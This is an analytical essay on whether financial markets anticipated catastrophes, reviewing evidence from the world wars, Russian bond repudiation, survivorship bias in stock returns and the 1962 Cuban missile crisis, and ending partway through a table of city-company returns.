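Investors who feared a war in 1938 expected gold and American shares to protect their savings, as they had after 1914. *The Economist* suggested both in October 1938, expecting high taxes and government controls to hold back British companies. New York was also out of reach of German bombers. But British shares did better than either. Ferguson reports that they rose by 63 per cent between September 1939 and May 1945, while the Dow Jones index rose by 6 per cent in sterling. With dividends included and inflation subtracted, British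 shares were on average 50 per cent above their 1938 level between 1939 and 1948, and American shares were 25 per cent above theirs.

Whether the hedge was a mistake depends on when the investor moved her money back to Britain. Białkowski and Ronn (2014), in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, measured share indices in dollars. The British index fell by 55.1 per cent between February 1938 and July 1940, then rose by 129.2 per cent by the end of May 1945, which left it about 3 per cent above its starting point. An investor who sold British shares for dollars in February 1938 and bought them back in July 1940 could have bought more than twice as many as she had sold. But France had just fallen, and buying British shares in July 1940 meant betting that Germany would not defeat Britain too. Investors who kept their money in New York were protected against a British defeat, and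 that protection looks like a poor investment because Britain survived.

### Share prices in Warsaw and Paris

Share prices fell less in the countries that Germany conquered than in those that survived. In Białkowski and Ronn's data, Polish shares fell by 23.2 per cent from their peak in February 1939 to the end of August, the last reading before the invasion. When trading stopped in France at the end of May 1940, shares were 22.9 per cent below their February 1938 level. In Sweden, which Germany never invaded, shares had fallen by 36.3 per cent by April 1940. Białkowski and Ronn conclude that investors in Poland and France had "no inkling" of how likely defeat was or what it would mean.

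This claim is too strong, because the Polish and French figures stop before the worst news arrived. British shares fell by 22.2 per cent in the seven months to the end of October 1939, almost exactly as much as Polish shares had fallen by August. The total British loss was larger because the British figures include the summer of 1940. The last French figure comes before Germany launched the second phase of its offensive on 5 June and took Paris on the 14th. It also does not show the earlier swings in French shares, which had fallen by 26 per cent at the outbreak of war, recovered over the quiet winter, then lost 22.4 per cent in May alone.

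A 23 per cent fall is also substantial. If conquest would make Polish shares worthless and investors were indifferent to risk, it corresponds to a rise of about 23 percentage points in the chance they assigned to conquest. That hardly seems complacent given what Poles could read. Britain and France had guaranteed the country's independence in March, and on 19 August Poland's most popular daily newspaper reported that the powers opposing Germany had overwhelming military superiority. Some of what Poles read was propaganda, but few investors had a better source.

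Białkowski and Ronn assume that local investors could obtain dollars, though perhaps at a high cost. Investors who could not obtain them could only switch into other Polish assets, so share prices may understate their fear. Poland's dollar bonds fell by 21.3 per cent over the same months, nearly as much as its shares, but one of its local-currency bonds fell by only 11.8 per cent. A Pole who foresaw the invasion could have escaped the loss by selling in February and moving the money abroad.

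### Controls and thin trading

Official support can keep a price high when investors are frightened. Ferguson attributes the fall in British long-term interest rates during the war to government controls on the capital market. In Białkowski and Ronn's data, a leading British government bond lost half its value between February 1938 and May 1940, but by August it was back at 80 per cent of its 1938 price, with the Battle of Britain still undecided. The recovery may show confidence, but, as Białkowski and Ronn note, only if the authorities were not propping up the price. Where a government or an exchange sets a minimum price, the quoted price can't fall below it, however many people want to sell.

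Zurich had few such controls, but trading became thin. Estimates from tax receipts suggest that turnover in foreign government bonds fell by about four fifths between 1937 and 1943, and Austrian bonds made up only about 6 per cent of that turnover. French and Belgian bonds did not trade from May 1940 to February 1941. Frey and Kucher report that the German invasion lowered their prices by 31 and 35 per cent, but these figures compare quotations nine months apart.

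A bond price also reflects only what creditors expect to receive, which can differ from how the country fares. When Germany annexed Austria, it accepted the Austrian debt but placed the bonds under its own strict currency rules. The 46 per cent fall of March 1938 may therefore reflect those rules as much as fear of war. Bondholders could also recover after a national disaster. None of the governments in the Zurich study formally repudiated its debt, and all of them resumed interest payments after the war.

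### Why investors foresaw 1939 but not 1914

Ferguson attributes the difference to experience. Many who managed money in 1938 remembered the losses that followed 1914, so they sold when war threatened again. He suggests, more tentatively, that such lessons stop affecting investors after about twenty-five years.

A simpler explanation is that the warnings were much clearer than in 1914. Between 1935 and 1938 Hitler reintroduced conscription, occupied the Rhineland, intervened in Spain, annexed Austria and threatened war over the Sudetenland. Newspaper readers could follow these events over several years, whereas in 1914 they had less than two weeks between the ultimatum to Serbia and Britain's entry into the war. Even an investor with no memory of 1914 would have had more reason to worry in 1938 than investors had in June 1914.

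To test the two explanations, we would need investors who received clear warnings but had no recent experience of a great war. Danes, Norwegians and Swedes come close because their countries had stayed neutral in the First World War. Their governments' bonds fell soon after the German-Soviet pact and the invasion of Poland. The Brussels investors whom Verdickt studied also sold on threats of war between 1885 and 1913, when western Europe had not seen a war between great powers for well over a decade. Investors therefore seem to react to a visible danger even without recent experience of war. The test is imperfect because Scandinavians could learn from other people's losses, and some had probably lost money on Russian or German bonds themselves.

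Memory of the previous war better explains why frightened investors bought gold and American shares, which had done well in it. It may also explain why the relief after Munich was so short, though by 1938 Hitler had broken several agreements, which was reason enough to doubt another. Ferguson's limit of twenty-five years is harder to support, because it rests on the same wars that Rey thought too few to generalise from.

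## Markets that were wiped out, and what the survivors hide

None of the governments in Frey and Kucher's Zurich study formally repudiated its debt, but on 8 February 1918 the Bolsheviks published a decree cancelling the bonds that the Tsar's government had issued. Owners of Russian companies also lost their property, as did Chinese shareholders after 1949. In both cases people in Paris, London and New York survived to count the losses, which makes these events market wipe-outs. They are a harder test of prices than the recoverable disasters of the two world wars. They also distort long-run averages, because a market that disappears tends to drop out of the data.

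### Russian bonds in Paris

From the 1890s the French government helped sell Russian bonds to its citizens to strengthen its ties with Russia. When it collected claims from French investors in 1919, 1.6 million came forward, and Russian securities made up about 4.5 per cent of French private wealth, according to *Why Do Investors Still Hope* (Oosterlinck, 2004).

Before the First World War, lenders asked for little compensation for this risk. In June 1914 a long-dated Russian bond yielded 4.13 per cent in London, and British consols yielded about 3.4 per cent. If investors were indifferent to risk and expected to recover nothing after a default, the gap implies a hazard rate of about 0.75 per cent, meaning the probability per year that a catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet. That adds up to less than 3 per cent by February 1918. The bond hardly traded, so the figure is rough. Such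 low odds may also have been reasonable at the time.

They became less reasonable as Russia's armies retreated. *Hope Springs Eternal* (Oosterlinck and Landon-Lane, 2006) separated news that moved the whole Paris market from news that moved only a Russian bond. It found no major Russian shock before the 1917 revolution, despite *The Economist*'s warning in 1885.

The price also held up after the decree. Oosterlinck used the daily Paris price lists to follow a 5 per cent bond issued in 1906, one of the most liquid Russian issues. Rumours of repudiation in mid-January 1918 lowered its price from 56 to 50.75 per cent of face value, but it traded at 55 the day after the decree. It never fell below 45 before the end of 1919, and it reached 62.5 on 21 October 1919. By comparison, German bonds in London mostly traded below 20 per cent of face value during the Second World War, although Germany had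 not repudiated them.

Bondholders could hope that somebody other than the Bolsheviks would pay. The White generals fighting the Bolsheviks recognised the debt to win Allied support. Countries that broke away from Russia might have to take on a share, because the Treaty of Berlin had assigned part of the Ottoman debt to Bulgaria, Montenegro and Serbia in 1878. The French government might also pay, since it had reimbursed its citizens for about half of what they invested in bonds that a new Mexican government rejected in the 1860s. The Russian bond rose by 8.7 per cent on rumours of a counter-revolution in April 1918. It reached 62.5 in October 1919, when one White army had taken Orel, on the road to Moscow, and another was fighting in the suburbs of Petrograd.

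We therefore can't infer from a price of 55 how likely investors thought a Bolshevik defeat was. The price could reflect a 55 per cent chance of full repayment and otherwise nothing, or a 10 per cent chance of full repayment and otherwise a certain French rescue at half of face value. The war had stopped traders from moving bonds between Paris and London, and prices in the two cities diverged as the French government hinted at a rescue and the British government mostly did not. Oosterlinck calls this a form of peso problem, in which investors priced in rescues that never came.

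Many holders could not have sold at the quoted price. In December 1917 a French financial newspaper reported that sellers of Russian bonds could find no buyers, and trading stayed thin until the following summer. In August 1919 the newspaper's journalists thought the quoted prices mainly reflected offers to buy from a few speculators gambling on a Russian recovery.

The White armies lost, and in March 1920 a Soviet commissar declared that his government would never discuss the old debt. In *Les emprunts russes sur la place de Paris*, a review of Oosterlinck's later book, Bonin (2018) recounts that French creditors tried to recover their money until at least 1926. The bonds kept trading until the 1990s, eventually for almost nothing, according to Toussaint (2017) in *Russian loans never die*.

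A French investor who foresaw all this could have benefited simply by selling her Russian bonds in Paris before the winter of 1917 and keeping the money in France. Even a holder who found a buyer on the day after the repudiation still got more than half of face value. An investor in Petrograd would have had to move her money abroad before the revolution.

### Shanghai, Berlin and Tokyo

There is much less evidence on Chinese shares. The Shanghai exchange closed when Japanese forces arrived in December 1941, reopened in 1946 and stopped trading in 1949. Communist troops took the city that May, and it had no stock exchange again until December 1990. Researchers testing whether Chinese investors expected the market to be wiped out have at most three years of prices, from a period of civil war and runaway inflation. Białkowski and Ronn wanted to repeat their study of Poland and France for Russia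 in 1917 and China in 1949, but had no market data for either.

Most shareholders in West Germany and Japan kept ownership of their companies but lost most of their money. The financial economists Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton, who have compiled returns for many countries since 1900, put the loss after inflation at about 91 per cent for German shares in 1948 and about 86 per cent for Japanese shares in 1946. The timing of these losses is less certain than their size. Global Financial Data's *The Nazis and the Stock Markets* lists price limits in Germany and a break in trading that began in 1943 or 1944 and lasted until June 1948. Tokyo's exchange was closed from September 1945 to May 1949. The German loss recorded for 1948 therefore probably built up over several years when shares had no free market price.

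Both markets then did very well. In Białkowski and Ronn's data, Japanese shares returned 14.4 per cent a year in dollars from July 1946 to 1996, before adjusting for inflation and excluding dividends. Over the whole period from 1921, they returned 7.9 per cent a year. German shares returned 10.5 per cent a year from 1957, but lost 4.6 per cent a year from 1921. A researcher whose sample starts when good data begin would conclude that these were two of the best markets in the world.

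### How survival raises the average

This is survivorship bias, the error of judging risk only from markets that lasted long enough to leave a full record. A small example shows how it works. Suppose that sixteen markets start at 100. Each decade a market's price rises by 50 or falls by 50 with equal odds, and a market that reaches zero closes for good. Nobody can expect to make money on average. If the sixteen markets turn out exactly in line with the odds, after forty years:

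| Number of markets | Final price |
|---|---|
| 1 | 300 |
| 4 | 200 |
| 5 | 100 |
| 6 | 0 (closed) |

The average over all sixteen markets is still 100. The ten survivors average 160, a gain of about 1.2 per cent a year that no investor had reason to expect at the start. When failure means losing everything, the survivors' average equals the average over all markets divided by the chance of survival, here 100/0.625. If the annual risk of failure (the hazard rate) is constant, the survivors' annual return overstates the expected return by about that rate.

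Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995), in *Survival*, worked out the consequences more generally, using a market that disappears when its price touches a floor. Suppose that the logarithm of the price has no trend and a yearly volatility of σ, and let *x* be the logarithm of the price divided by the floor. Among markets that never touch the floor, the logarithm then grows on average by

σ²/x a year

At a volatility of 20 per cent, a market at twice its floor appears to grow by 5.8 per cent a year, and one at ten times its floor by 1.7 per cent. Brown and colleagues pointed out two consequences. Survivors seem to earn more early in their history than later, when they are further from the floor. More volatile survivors also seem to earn more, even if investors were never paid for taking risk, because a volatile market that started near the floor could only survive by rising.

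### The record of 39 markets

Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share prices from 39 countries, going back to the 1920s. From 1921 to 1996 American shares rose by 4.3 per cent a year after inflation, faster than those of any other country in the study. The median for the others was 0.8 per cent. Over 75 years, 100 invested at the American rate grows to about 2,350, and at the median rate to about 180. These figures leave out dividends, which were a large part of shareholders' returns.

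When a market stopped trading and later reopened, the researchers spread the price change evenly over the gap if they could link the prices before and after. For markets that vanished without such a link, including those of Poland, Hungary and Romania, they assumed a loss of 75 per cent in the final month. The 39 markets do not include Russia or China.

NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), which summarises an earlier version of the study, reports that markets that later became extinct fell by 27 per cent in the year before the break, while those that recovered fell by 16 per cent. Investors may therefore have had some sense of which countries were in the greatest danger, although the extinct group contains only about half a dozen markets.

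But a fall of 27 per cent is a weak warning. In *Is The United States A Lucky Survivor*, van Binsbergen, Hua and Wachter (2020) studied 55 countries over the century from 1920 and estimated that an average country's shares have about a 9 per cent chance of losing more than 30 per cent in a given year. That is roughly once a decade, and most markets survive such falls, so an investor who sold every time would have left many markets that later recovered.

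The gap between 4.3 and 0.8 per cent does not measure survivorship bias alone. It compares the best of 39 markets with a typical one, and the best would stand out even if none had failed. The median also counts Uruguay as much as Britain. Jorion and Goetzmann therefore built indices that weight countries by the size of their economies. Białkowski and Ronn recalculated these with other data, and then again on the assumption that shareholders lost everything whenever a country lost its basic rights:

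| Shares, 1921–1996, in dollars before inflation and without dividends | Average yearly return (per cent) | Final value of $1 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.99 | $104 |
| Other countries, Jorion and Goetzmann's method | 6.84 | $102 |
| Other countries, total loss when rights ended | 5.79 | $47 |

With the first method, an investor who spread her money over the rest of the world ended up with almost as much as one who held only American shares. With the second, she ended up with less than half as much.

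The second method overstates most shareholders' losses. It sets German shares to zero in 1933, when Hitler's government took dictatorial powers, and French shares to zero in June 1940. Białkowski and Ronn argue that wealth has no value to owners who cannot freely spend it. This was true of the people the Nazis robbed and murdered, but many other Germans and French people kept their shares and could sell them later. Total loss is the right assumption for Russia and China.

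### How much of the American return was luck

The equity premium is how much more shares return, on average, than safe government debt. In the United States it has been about 6 per cent a year, more than standard theories of risk can easily explain. If most of it is explained by the American market having survived, American investors were mainly lucky.

Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, derived a relationship between the size of the bias and the chance of survival, and found that a large bias requires an implausibly high chance that the market would fail. In the floor model, a market that starts at twice its floor, with a volatility of 20 per cent and no trend, has a 31 per cent chance of lasting 75 years. The survivors grow by about 2 per cent a year, so even a bias of 2 points requires more than two thirds of markets to fail within 75 years.

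Far fewer markets failed. If 6 of Jorion and Goetzmann's 39 markets disappeared and their investors lost everything, the simple rule from the sixteen-market example gives a bias of about 0.2 percentage points a year. The count of 6 is on the low side because it treats Germany and Japan as survivors. Van Binsbergen and colleagues found that almost half of their 55 markets stopped trading at some point. Even if half of all markets had failed completely within 75 years, the bias would be only about 0.9 points a year.

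Dimson, Marsh and Staunton added Russia and China to their world index as total losses and found that it made little difference. Nine large and medium-sized markets, including the American, British, French and German ones, made up 87 per cent of the world's share value in 1900. Had every other market gone to zero, a world investor would have lost 13 per cent of her money once, which lowers the annual return over 114 years by about 0.12 points. In their data for 1900 to 2010, the average premium over American treasury bills was 7.2 per cent for the United States and 5.9 per cent for the world. Looking only at the successful American market therefore raises the measured premium by 1.3 points, much more than leaving out Russia and China does.

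A world index is little comfort to somebody who owned only Russian shares, and for most of the century few people could spread their savings over the whole world. An investor in one country needs to know how often markets like hers crash. van Binsbergen and colleagues imagine an American who learns about this from other countries as well as her own. If her own market has had *k* crashes in *n* years, she estimates the yearly risk as

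(k + α)/(n + α + β)

where α and β work like crashes and calm years borrowed from elsewhere. The United States had a crash of more than 30 per cent in 5 per cent of years, and the model raises the risk to 6.43 per cent. By a rough calculation, this is as if she had added fifty years of an average country's experience to the American century. Countries with short records borrow more. Neither Switzerland nor Morocco had a crash of this size, but the model rates Morocco as riskier because its record is much shorter.

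An earlier version of *Is the United States a Lucky Survivor* concludes that 2 of the 6 percentage points of the American equity premium came from luck and learning. Investors were lucky that crashes they had feared did not happen. They also gradually came to see the United States as safer and paid more for its shares, which raised returns but cannot be repeated for ever. The published version (van Binsbergen, Hua and colleagues, 2025) also attributes about one third of the premium to survivorship bias.

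This conflicts with Li and Xu less than it seems to. The extra crash risk is only 1.43 percentage points a year, and if shares lose 40 per cent in a typical crash, that extra risk lowers the expected return by about 0.6 points. The rest presumably comes from investors' gloomier beliefs earlier in the century. An investor in 1920 had good reason for such beliefs, since Argentina was then one of the ten richest countries and its shares later did badly. Both results leave most of the American premium unexplained.

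Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2022), in *Stocks for the Long Run?*, simulated thirty-year histories by joining stretches of historical returns from 39 developed countries between 1841 and 2019. In 12 per cent of them, an investor who held her own country's shares lost money after inflation. Estimates from American data alone make such a loss look very unlikely.

### Where the correction stops

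Each of these corrections fills a gap in one country's record with records kept in another. Oosterlinck could follow the Russian bond after the revolution because the Paris stock exchange still printed daily price lists. Archives outside Poland had kept the Polish market's prices, so Jorion and Goetzmann could count that market as a loss.

Nobody can correct for extinction in this way. Van Binsbergen and colleagues count the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis as part of America's good luck, but their method relies on data from countries where someone survived to record the disaster. Suppose humanity had faced an extinction hazard rate of 1 per cent a year for 75 years. It would have had a 47 per cent chance of surviving, and the survivors would find no extinctions in their records, just as if there had been no danger. Their shares and bonds would both have returned about 1 percentage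 point a year more than investors could have expected at the start. The equity premium would not reveal this, because it is the difference between the two returns.

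## Market prices from the Korean War to the Cuban missile crisis

The atomic bomb only gradually changed what a world war could do to investors. When North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, the Soviet Union had at most 5 usable atomic bombs and the United States had 369, according to Ferguson. Investors could still imagine a third world war fought mainly with conventional weapons and ask which assets would survive it.

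### Korea in 1950

Investors sold at first. The S&P index fell 5.38 per cent on the first trading day of the war, 1.10 per cent on the next and 3.70 per cent later that week, when newspapers reported fears of a long war. Japanese bonds fell because Japan was close to the fighting, while London dealers marked prices down only as a precaution. Ferguson calls the effect modest and short-lived by the standards of 1914 and 1939, though the three American falls compound to nearly 10 per cent.

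Commodity prices, by contrast, rose. Investors bought shares in Rhodesian copper mines, and gold rose in the few places where it still traded freely. By mid-July *The Economist* described a boom in commodity prices and expected rearmament to make copper, rubber, tin, lead and cotton even more expensive. During the war, the peak price rises for most commodities ranged from 14 per cent for wheat to 79 per cent for sugar.

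Ferguson explains these purchases by what investors had learned from the Second World War. Prices had not fallen back after it, as they had after the First. Investors concluded that another major war would raise prices permanently, which would hurt holders of bonds with fixed payments and help holders of copper. They also expected governments to restrict consumer credit, which would hurt makers of cars and televisions.

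The commodity boom is weak evidence that investors feared a world war, because investors who expected the war to stay in Korea and the United States to rearm would also have had reason to buy commodities. Their reaction to later news is better evidence. China entered the war in the autumn of 1950, General MacArthur pressed Truman to allow atomic weapons, and Truman dismissed him in April 1951. Ferguson finds that the Chinese advance and the dismissal hardly moved markets, although he thinks the war could have spread at any time in its first year.

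Gold, the traditional refuge, lost value over the whole war. American shares did better after inflation than British or German shares and bonds. German shares did not catch up until long after the danger had passed. Investors may have feared Soviet reprisals against Germany, but the country was also still recovering from the Second World War.

### A lithium company and the hydrogen bomb

An episode from 1953 and 1954 suggests that share prices could sometimes reflect military secrets. American engineers were developing a hydrogen bomb light enough for an aircraft to carry. Armen Alchian, an economist at the military research institute RAND, wanted to know what fuel it used, but his colleagues refused to tell him. He looked up which companies produced the likely metals, including lithium, beryllium and thorium, and compared their share prices. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's price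 stood out. Alchian circulated a memorandum called "The Stock Market Speaks", and the head of RAND made him withdraw it. The bomb that the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954 used lithium.

The memorandum is lost, so Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, repeated the exercise with daily prices from the *Wall Street Journal*. The lithium company's shares rose 73 per cent, from $5.125 at the end of 1953 to $8.875 on the last trading day before the test. Over the full year 1954 they gained 461 per cent, compared with between 61 and 64 per cent for the three other metal producers in the comparison and 43 per cent for the Dow Jones index.

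Public information can explain some of this. On 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that lithium was the key to a new, more easily transported hydrogen bomb, so buyers in February could have learned it from the newspaper. The company's ordinary business was also doing well. It earned 26 cents a share in the first nine months of 1953, up from 3 cents a year earlier. Alchian's memory of the prices is also unreliable. He recalled a rise from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December, but the shares reached $13 only in March, after the test.

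Struby's *Explosive returns* (2024) tested the rise that Alchian could have seen before the end of 1953, just over 20 per cent from the beginning of August. Against a baseline of normal returns from January to July, the gain became statistically significant in mid-November. The result weakens if the baseline period ends in June. If the baseline also includes the last nine months of 1954, the gains are mostly insignificant until late March. Struby suggests that some traders may simply have known about the good profits before the company reported them on 30 November.

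The buyers were right about the company, whose sales grew fivefold between 1953 and 1956. Insider trading was still largely unrestricted, so anyone who knew about the bomb had a strong reason to buy. It is plausible that people who knew the secret pushed up the price, but Alchian's correct guess does not prove it.

### October 1962, day by day

American shares had already fallen sharply when the Cuban missile crisis began. The S&P index was down 27 per cent by June, and its worst day was 28 May, when it lost 6.68 per cent. Newspapers linked that fall to President Kennedy's quarrel with the steel companies over prices, but the financial writer John Brooks thought nobody could explain it.

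Most of the news about Cuba came later. In late August the State Department told reporters about a military build-up on the island, and on Friday 21 September the Soviet Union warned of possible war. The S&P fell by 1.84 per cent the following Monday, but it fell by more on nine other days that year.

On 16 October Kennedy's advisers saw spy-plane photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. They kept the discovery secret for six days. On Monday 22 October the Dow Jones index fell by 1.85 per cent on rumours that the United States was about to act. At seven that evening, after the exchange had closed, Kennedy announced the discovery on television and said that the navy would stop further military shipments to Cuba.

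The S&P fell by 2.67 per cent on Tuesday 23 October, its third-largest fall of the year. Toronto's index lost 1.78 per cent, while Mexico City's rose. On Wednesday the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised in a letter to take no rash decisions and called for a summit. The S&P rose by 3.22 per cent, which left it about half a per cent higher than before Kennedy's address.

The danger had not passed. On 25 October, according to Ferguson, American commanders put their nuclear bombers and missiles on the highest alert short of war. The next day Kennedy said privately that diplomacy was unlikely to succeed and that the alternative was probably an air strike and an invasion. He did not know that the Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons to use against invaders.

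On Saturday 27 October the government announced that it was recalling about 14,000 air force reservists. New York's exchange was closed for the weekend, so shareholders could not trade on the news. On Sunday morning Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. The S&P rose 2.16 per cent on Monday, and American, Canadian and Mexican shares all went on to a long recovery.

On 23, 24 and 29 October 1962, the S&P 500 moved four to six times as much as on an average day. Lars Christensen, an analyst at Danske Bank, was therefore wrong to claim that the index "flat-lined" during the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis, a claim repeated in City AM's *The S&P500 says the Cuban missile crisis never happened*. A *Financial Times* column quoted in *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2022) puts the total fall at about 7 per cent, mostly recovered by the time Khrushchev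 gave way. Much of that fall must have come before Kennedy's address.

Other markets were calmer. Burdekin and Siklos found that the gaps between long-term and short-term yields on US government debt widened slightly in the weeks before the crisis, jumped on a few days during it, and mostly narrowed afterwards. The gap can widen because investors sell long bonds or because they rush into short ones, so it is an ambiguous sign of fear. Commodity prices rose far less than in the boom of 1950. They went up on the day of the address and the day after, mainly because food became more expensive, and then drifted down.

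In London, *The Economist* reported a large movement out of paper money and securities into gold. The gold price barely changed, because the Bank of England and other central banks were jointly controlling it.

### The crisis in three stock markets

Burdekin and Siklos wanted to know whether the crisis had a measurable effect once they allowed for the other things that move shares. They copied daily Canadian and Mexican index values out of old newspapers and combined them with the S&P. Their basic equation was:

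R(t) = α + βR(t−1) + δK(t) + γS(t) + ε(t)

*R* is the day's return, *K* is a measure of uncertainty taken from recent US returns, *S* is the change in the gap between ten-year and five-year US yields, and *ε* is noise. They then searched for structural breaks in these relationships.

The answer depends on which years the researchers included. With data for 1962 to 1965, they found only one American break, on 14 June 1962, four months before the crisis. With data for 1962 alone, they found American breaks on 23 October, the day after Kennedy's address, and on 14 November. This second result is weaker than it looks, because only about fifteen trading days lie between the two breaks, and the researchers had to estimate a full set of coefficients from them. In the 1962 data, Canada's break was on 24 July and Mexico's was on 6 December, and neither date has an obvious link to the missiles.

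They also estimated the effect of the crisis directly, using a model that allows share volatility to change over time. American returns were 0.38 percentage points a day lower between 16 and 28 October than they would otherwise have been. The standard error is 0.18, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.7. Over nine trading days, the estimate comes to about 3.4 per cent. If investors were indifferent to risk, this corresponds to a rise in the chance of nuclear war of 3.4 percentage points if they expected war to make shares worthless, or about 7 points if they expected shares to halve.

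Even this estimate is fragile. Burdekin and Siklos found no significant effect in any of the three countries when their model did not allow for changing volatility. Their crisis period also begins on 16 October, so it includes four trading days when the public did not yet know about the missiles.

The paper's main conclusion rests on the worst days. An ordinary regression estimates how the average return changes with uncertainty. Burdekin and Siklos instead estimated how uncertainty affects the threshold below which only the worst 1 per cent, or the worst 10 per cent, of returns fall. The table gives the change in that threshold, in percentage points, when their measure of American uncertainty rises by one unit:

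| Market | Worst 1 per cent of days | Worst 10 per cent of days |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.08 | −0.40 |
| Canada | −1.28 | −0.28 |
| Mexico | −1.07 | −0.38 |

They conclude that the crisis made uncertainty more damaging on the very worst days. The table does not support this, because these regressions cover 1962 to 1965 and have no separate term for the crisis. The American sample has 559 days, so the worst 1 per cent is only about six days. The figure of −1.08 is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

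The measure of uncertainty is a bigger problem. Researchers would normally take it from option prices or something similar, but no such daily data exist for 1962. Burdekin and Siklos used kurtosis, which describes how much of the variation in a set of numbers comes from a few extreme ones. They calculated it over three days at a time, using each return's distance from the average and dividing the mean of the fourth powers of those distances by the square of the mean of their squares.

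With only three numbers, the standard formula always gives 1.5, unless all three are identical. Returns of −6, 0 and +6 per cent get the same score as returns of −0.1, 0 and +0.1 per cent. Burdekin and Siklos's measure does vary, so they must have calculated it differently, perhaps by using distances from a long-run average near zero. In that case the score runs from 1 to 3 and depends on how much the three movements differ in size. Three consecutive falls of 5 per cent would score about 1, the calmest possible reading, while a movement of 0.2 per cent between two flat days would score about 3.

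This could also produce the pattern in the table without any fear of war. A very large fall is usually much bigger than the price moves on the days around it, so that day gets a high score. Large falls and high "uncertainty" would then occur together simply because of how the score is calculated.

The estimates of volatility are more convincing. Burdekin and Siklos found that American share volatility peaked three times between 1962 and 1965, around the time of Kennedy's dispute with the steel industry, the missile crisis and his assassination. So investors reacted to the crisis, but they did not push prices down very far.

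### Why the fall was so small

Ferguson points out that investors knew far less than historians do now. They had not heard about the nuclear alert, the invasion plans or the short-range weapons. If ignorance explains the small fall, prices should have responded to public news but not to secret developments, and this is largely what happened. Shares rose on Khrushchev's letter while the danger hidden from the public was growing.

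But shareholders could see from public news, without secret briefings, that nuclear war had become more likely. Eichengreen, in his comment on Ferguson's paper, recalled that his parents woke him after the address and that he saw from their faces how serious it was. Canada's prime minister said that evening that the bases threatened most North American cities.

Investors may instead have already allowed for the danger, as City AM argues. If so, shares should have fallen as the news from Cuba got worse and risen strongly once the threat was gone. The recovery after 28 October fits this explanation, although the American economy was also picking up. But the earlier fall fits it badly, because most of it came before the reports of a military build-up in August. Mexican shares held steady in those months, even though Mexico is also close to Cuba. Burdekin and Siklos accept that nobody can determine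 how much of the decline was due to Cuba. Investors may also have been allowing for nuclear war since the 1950s, but a constant allowance would not show up in the price changes of 1962.

Nearly every European country had capital controls restricting the movement of money abroad, and central banks held down the price of gold, so frightened people would have tried to move their savings without much effect on prices. This seems to have happened in the London gold market. These controls can't explain the American share index, because Americans were free to sell their shares and hold cash or government bills.

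*The Economist* argued on 27 October, before the crisis was over, that "no considered view is possible". It reported that most investors had kept their holdings and refused to make forecasts that would hardly matter even if they came true. Ferguson finds this the most persuasive explanation. He argues that a war with hydrogen bombs was beyond calculation and that investors were probably best advised to carry on as usual.

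If the investors with most of the money had behaved this way, good news about the crisis should have moved prices as little as bad news did. Instead the S&P rose sharply on Khrushchev's letter and again when the crisis ended, so some investors clearly had a view about the odds and traded on it. The magazine may still have been right about most investors, since a minority of active traders can set the price. Rey also objected that, in most economic models, people who really thought the world might end would run down their savings, even if they could not hedge.

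The price movements that week best fit investors who followed the public news and thought war unlikely. The peaceful ending doesn't show whether they should have been much more frightened, because peace would have been the more likely outcome even if the chance of war had been 30 per cent. The absence of war is therefore not enough to support Christensen's claim that the market was "of course right".

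### Later crises

Investors paid less and less attention to superpower crises after 1962. Ferguson finds that they treated the Vietnam War and the Middle Eastern wars of the 1970s mainly as causes of inflation. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, investors on Wall Street were much more interested in the Federal Reserve. Henry Kaufman, then the chief bond analyst at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, recalled that the Fed's tightening raised bond yields far more than the invasion did.

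Ferguson thinks each peaceful settlement made the next crisis seem less alarming, as the diplomatic successes between 1880 and 1914 had. Investors also had some reason to relax, since the two governments signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August 1963 and later agreed to limit their weapons. But the damage a war could do kept growing despite these limits. If war became less likely but more destructive, the expected loss could have risen or fallen, so investors' declining interest is not good evidence that the danger was shrinking.

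## Did investors price nuclear destruction in 1962?

The fall in American shares on 23 October 1962 could have had causes other than fear of nuclear destruction. Kennedy had told the country to expect a long period of sacrifice, and reporters were writing about a war economy. Steel shares rose by 1.41 per cent that day, while shares in toy makers fell by 8.84 per cent. Investors who expected more arms production and less consumer spending would have traded this way even if they thought no bomb would fall.

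*No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?* (Finer 2021), a University of Chicago doctoral dissertation, compared companies in likely target cities with companies elsewhere to test whether the risk of nuclear war itself affected prices. If investors were allowing for nuclear destruction, shares of companies in the target cities should have fallen more.

### Companies in the target cities

Finer used annual reports to locate the headquarters of 601 companies on the New York Stock Exchange. Of these, 387 were in the ten most populous urban areas, including 207 in and around New York. Investors had good reason to think large cities were in more danger. In a 1951 poll, Americans expected the Soviet Union to bomb the biggest and most important cities first, above all New York. The National Security Council's secret war games also predicted strikes on major cities and military bases.

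The comparison uses this equation:

R(i) = δC(i) + industry effect + b₁M(i) + b₂S(i) + b₃V(i) + ε(i)

*R* is a company's return on 23 October. *C* is 1 if its headquarters are in one of the ten areas and 0 otherwise. *M*, *S* and *V* measure how closely its shares usually follow the whole market, small companies and cheap companies. The industry effect removes differences between industries, such as steel and toys, and *ε* is noise. *δ* is the remaining gap in returns between city companies and others. Finer left out industries with only one company, which reduced the sample to 568.

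Headquarters location is a crude measure of danger, because a company run from Manhattan may have its factories in Ohio and customers everywhere. This puts some companies in the wrong group, which should make any gap between the two groups look smaller than it was.

City companies did 0.73 percentage points worse than the others. The standard error is about 0.19, so the true gap was probably between 0.4 and 1.1 points. On 22 October, before the address, the gap was 0.06 points.

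| Companies | Gap on 23 October (percentage points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest urban areas | −0.73 | yes |
| Ten largest areas, larger half of companies | −0.99 | yes |
| Ten largest areas, smaller half of companies | −0.30 | no |
| New York area | −0.78 | yes |
| Chicago area | −0.69 | yes |
| Philadelphia area | −0.24 | no |
| Pittsburgh area | +0.05 | no |
| Florida (6 companies) | −3.22 | yes |
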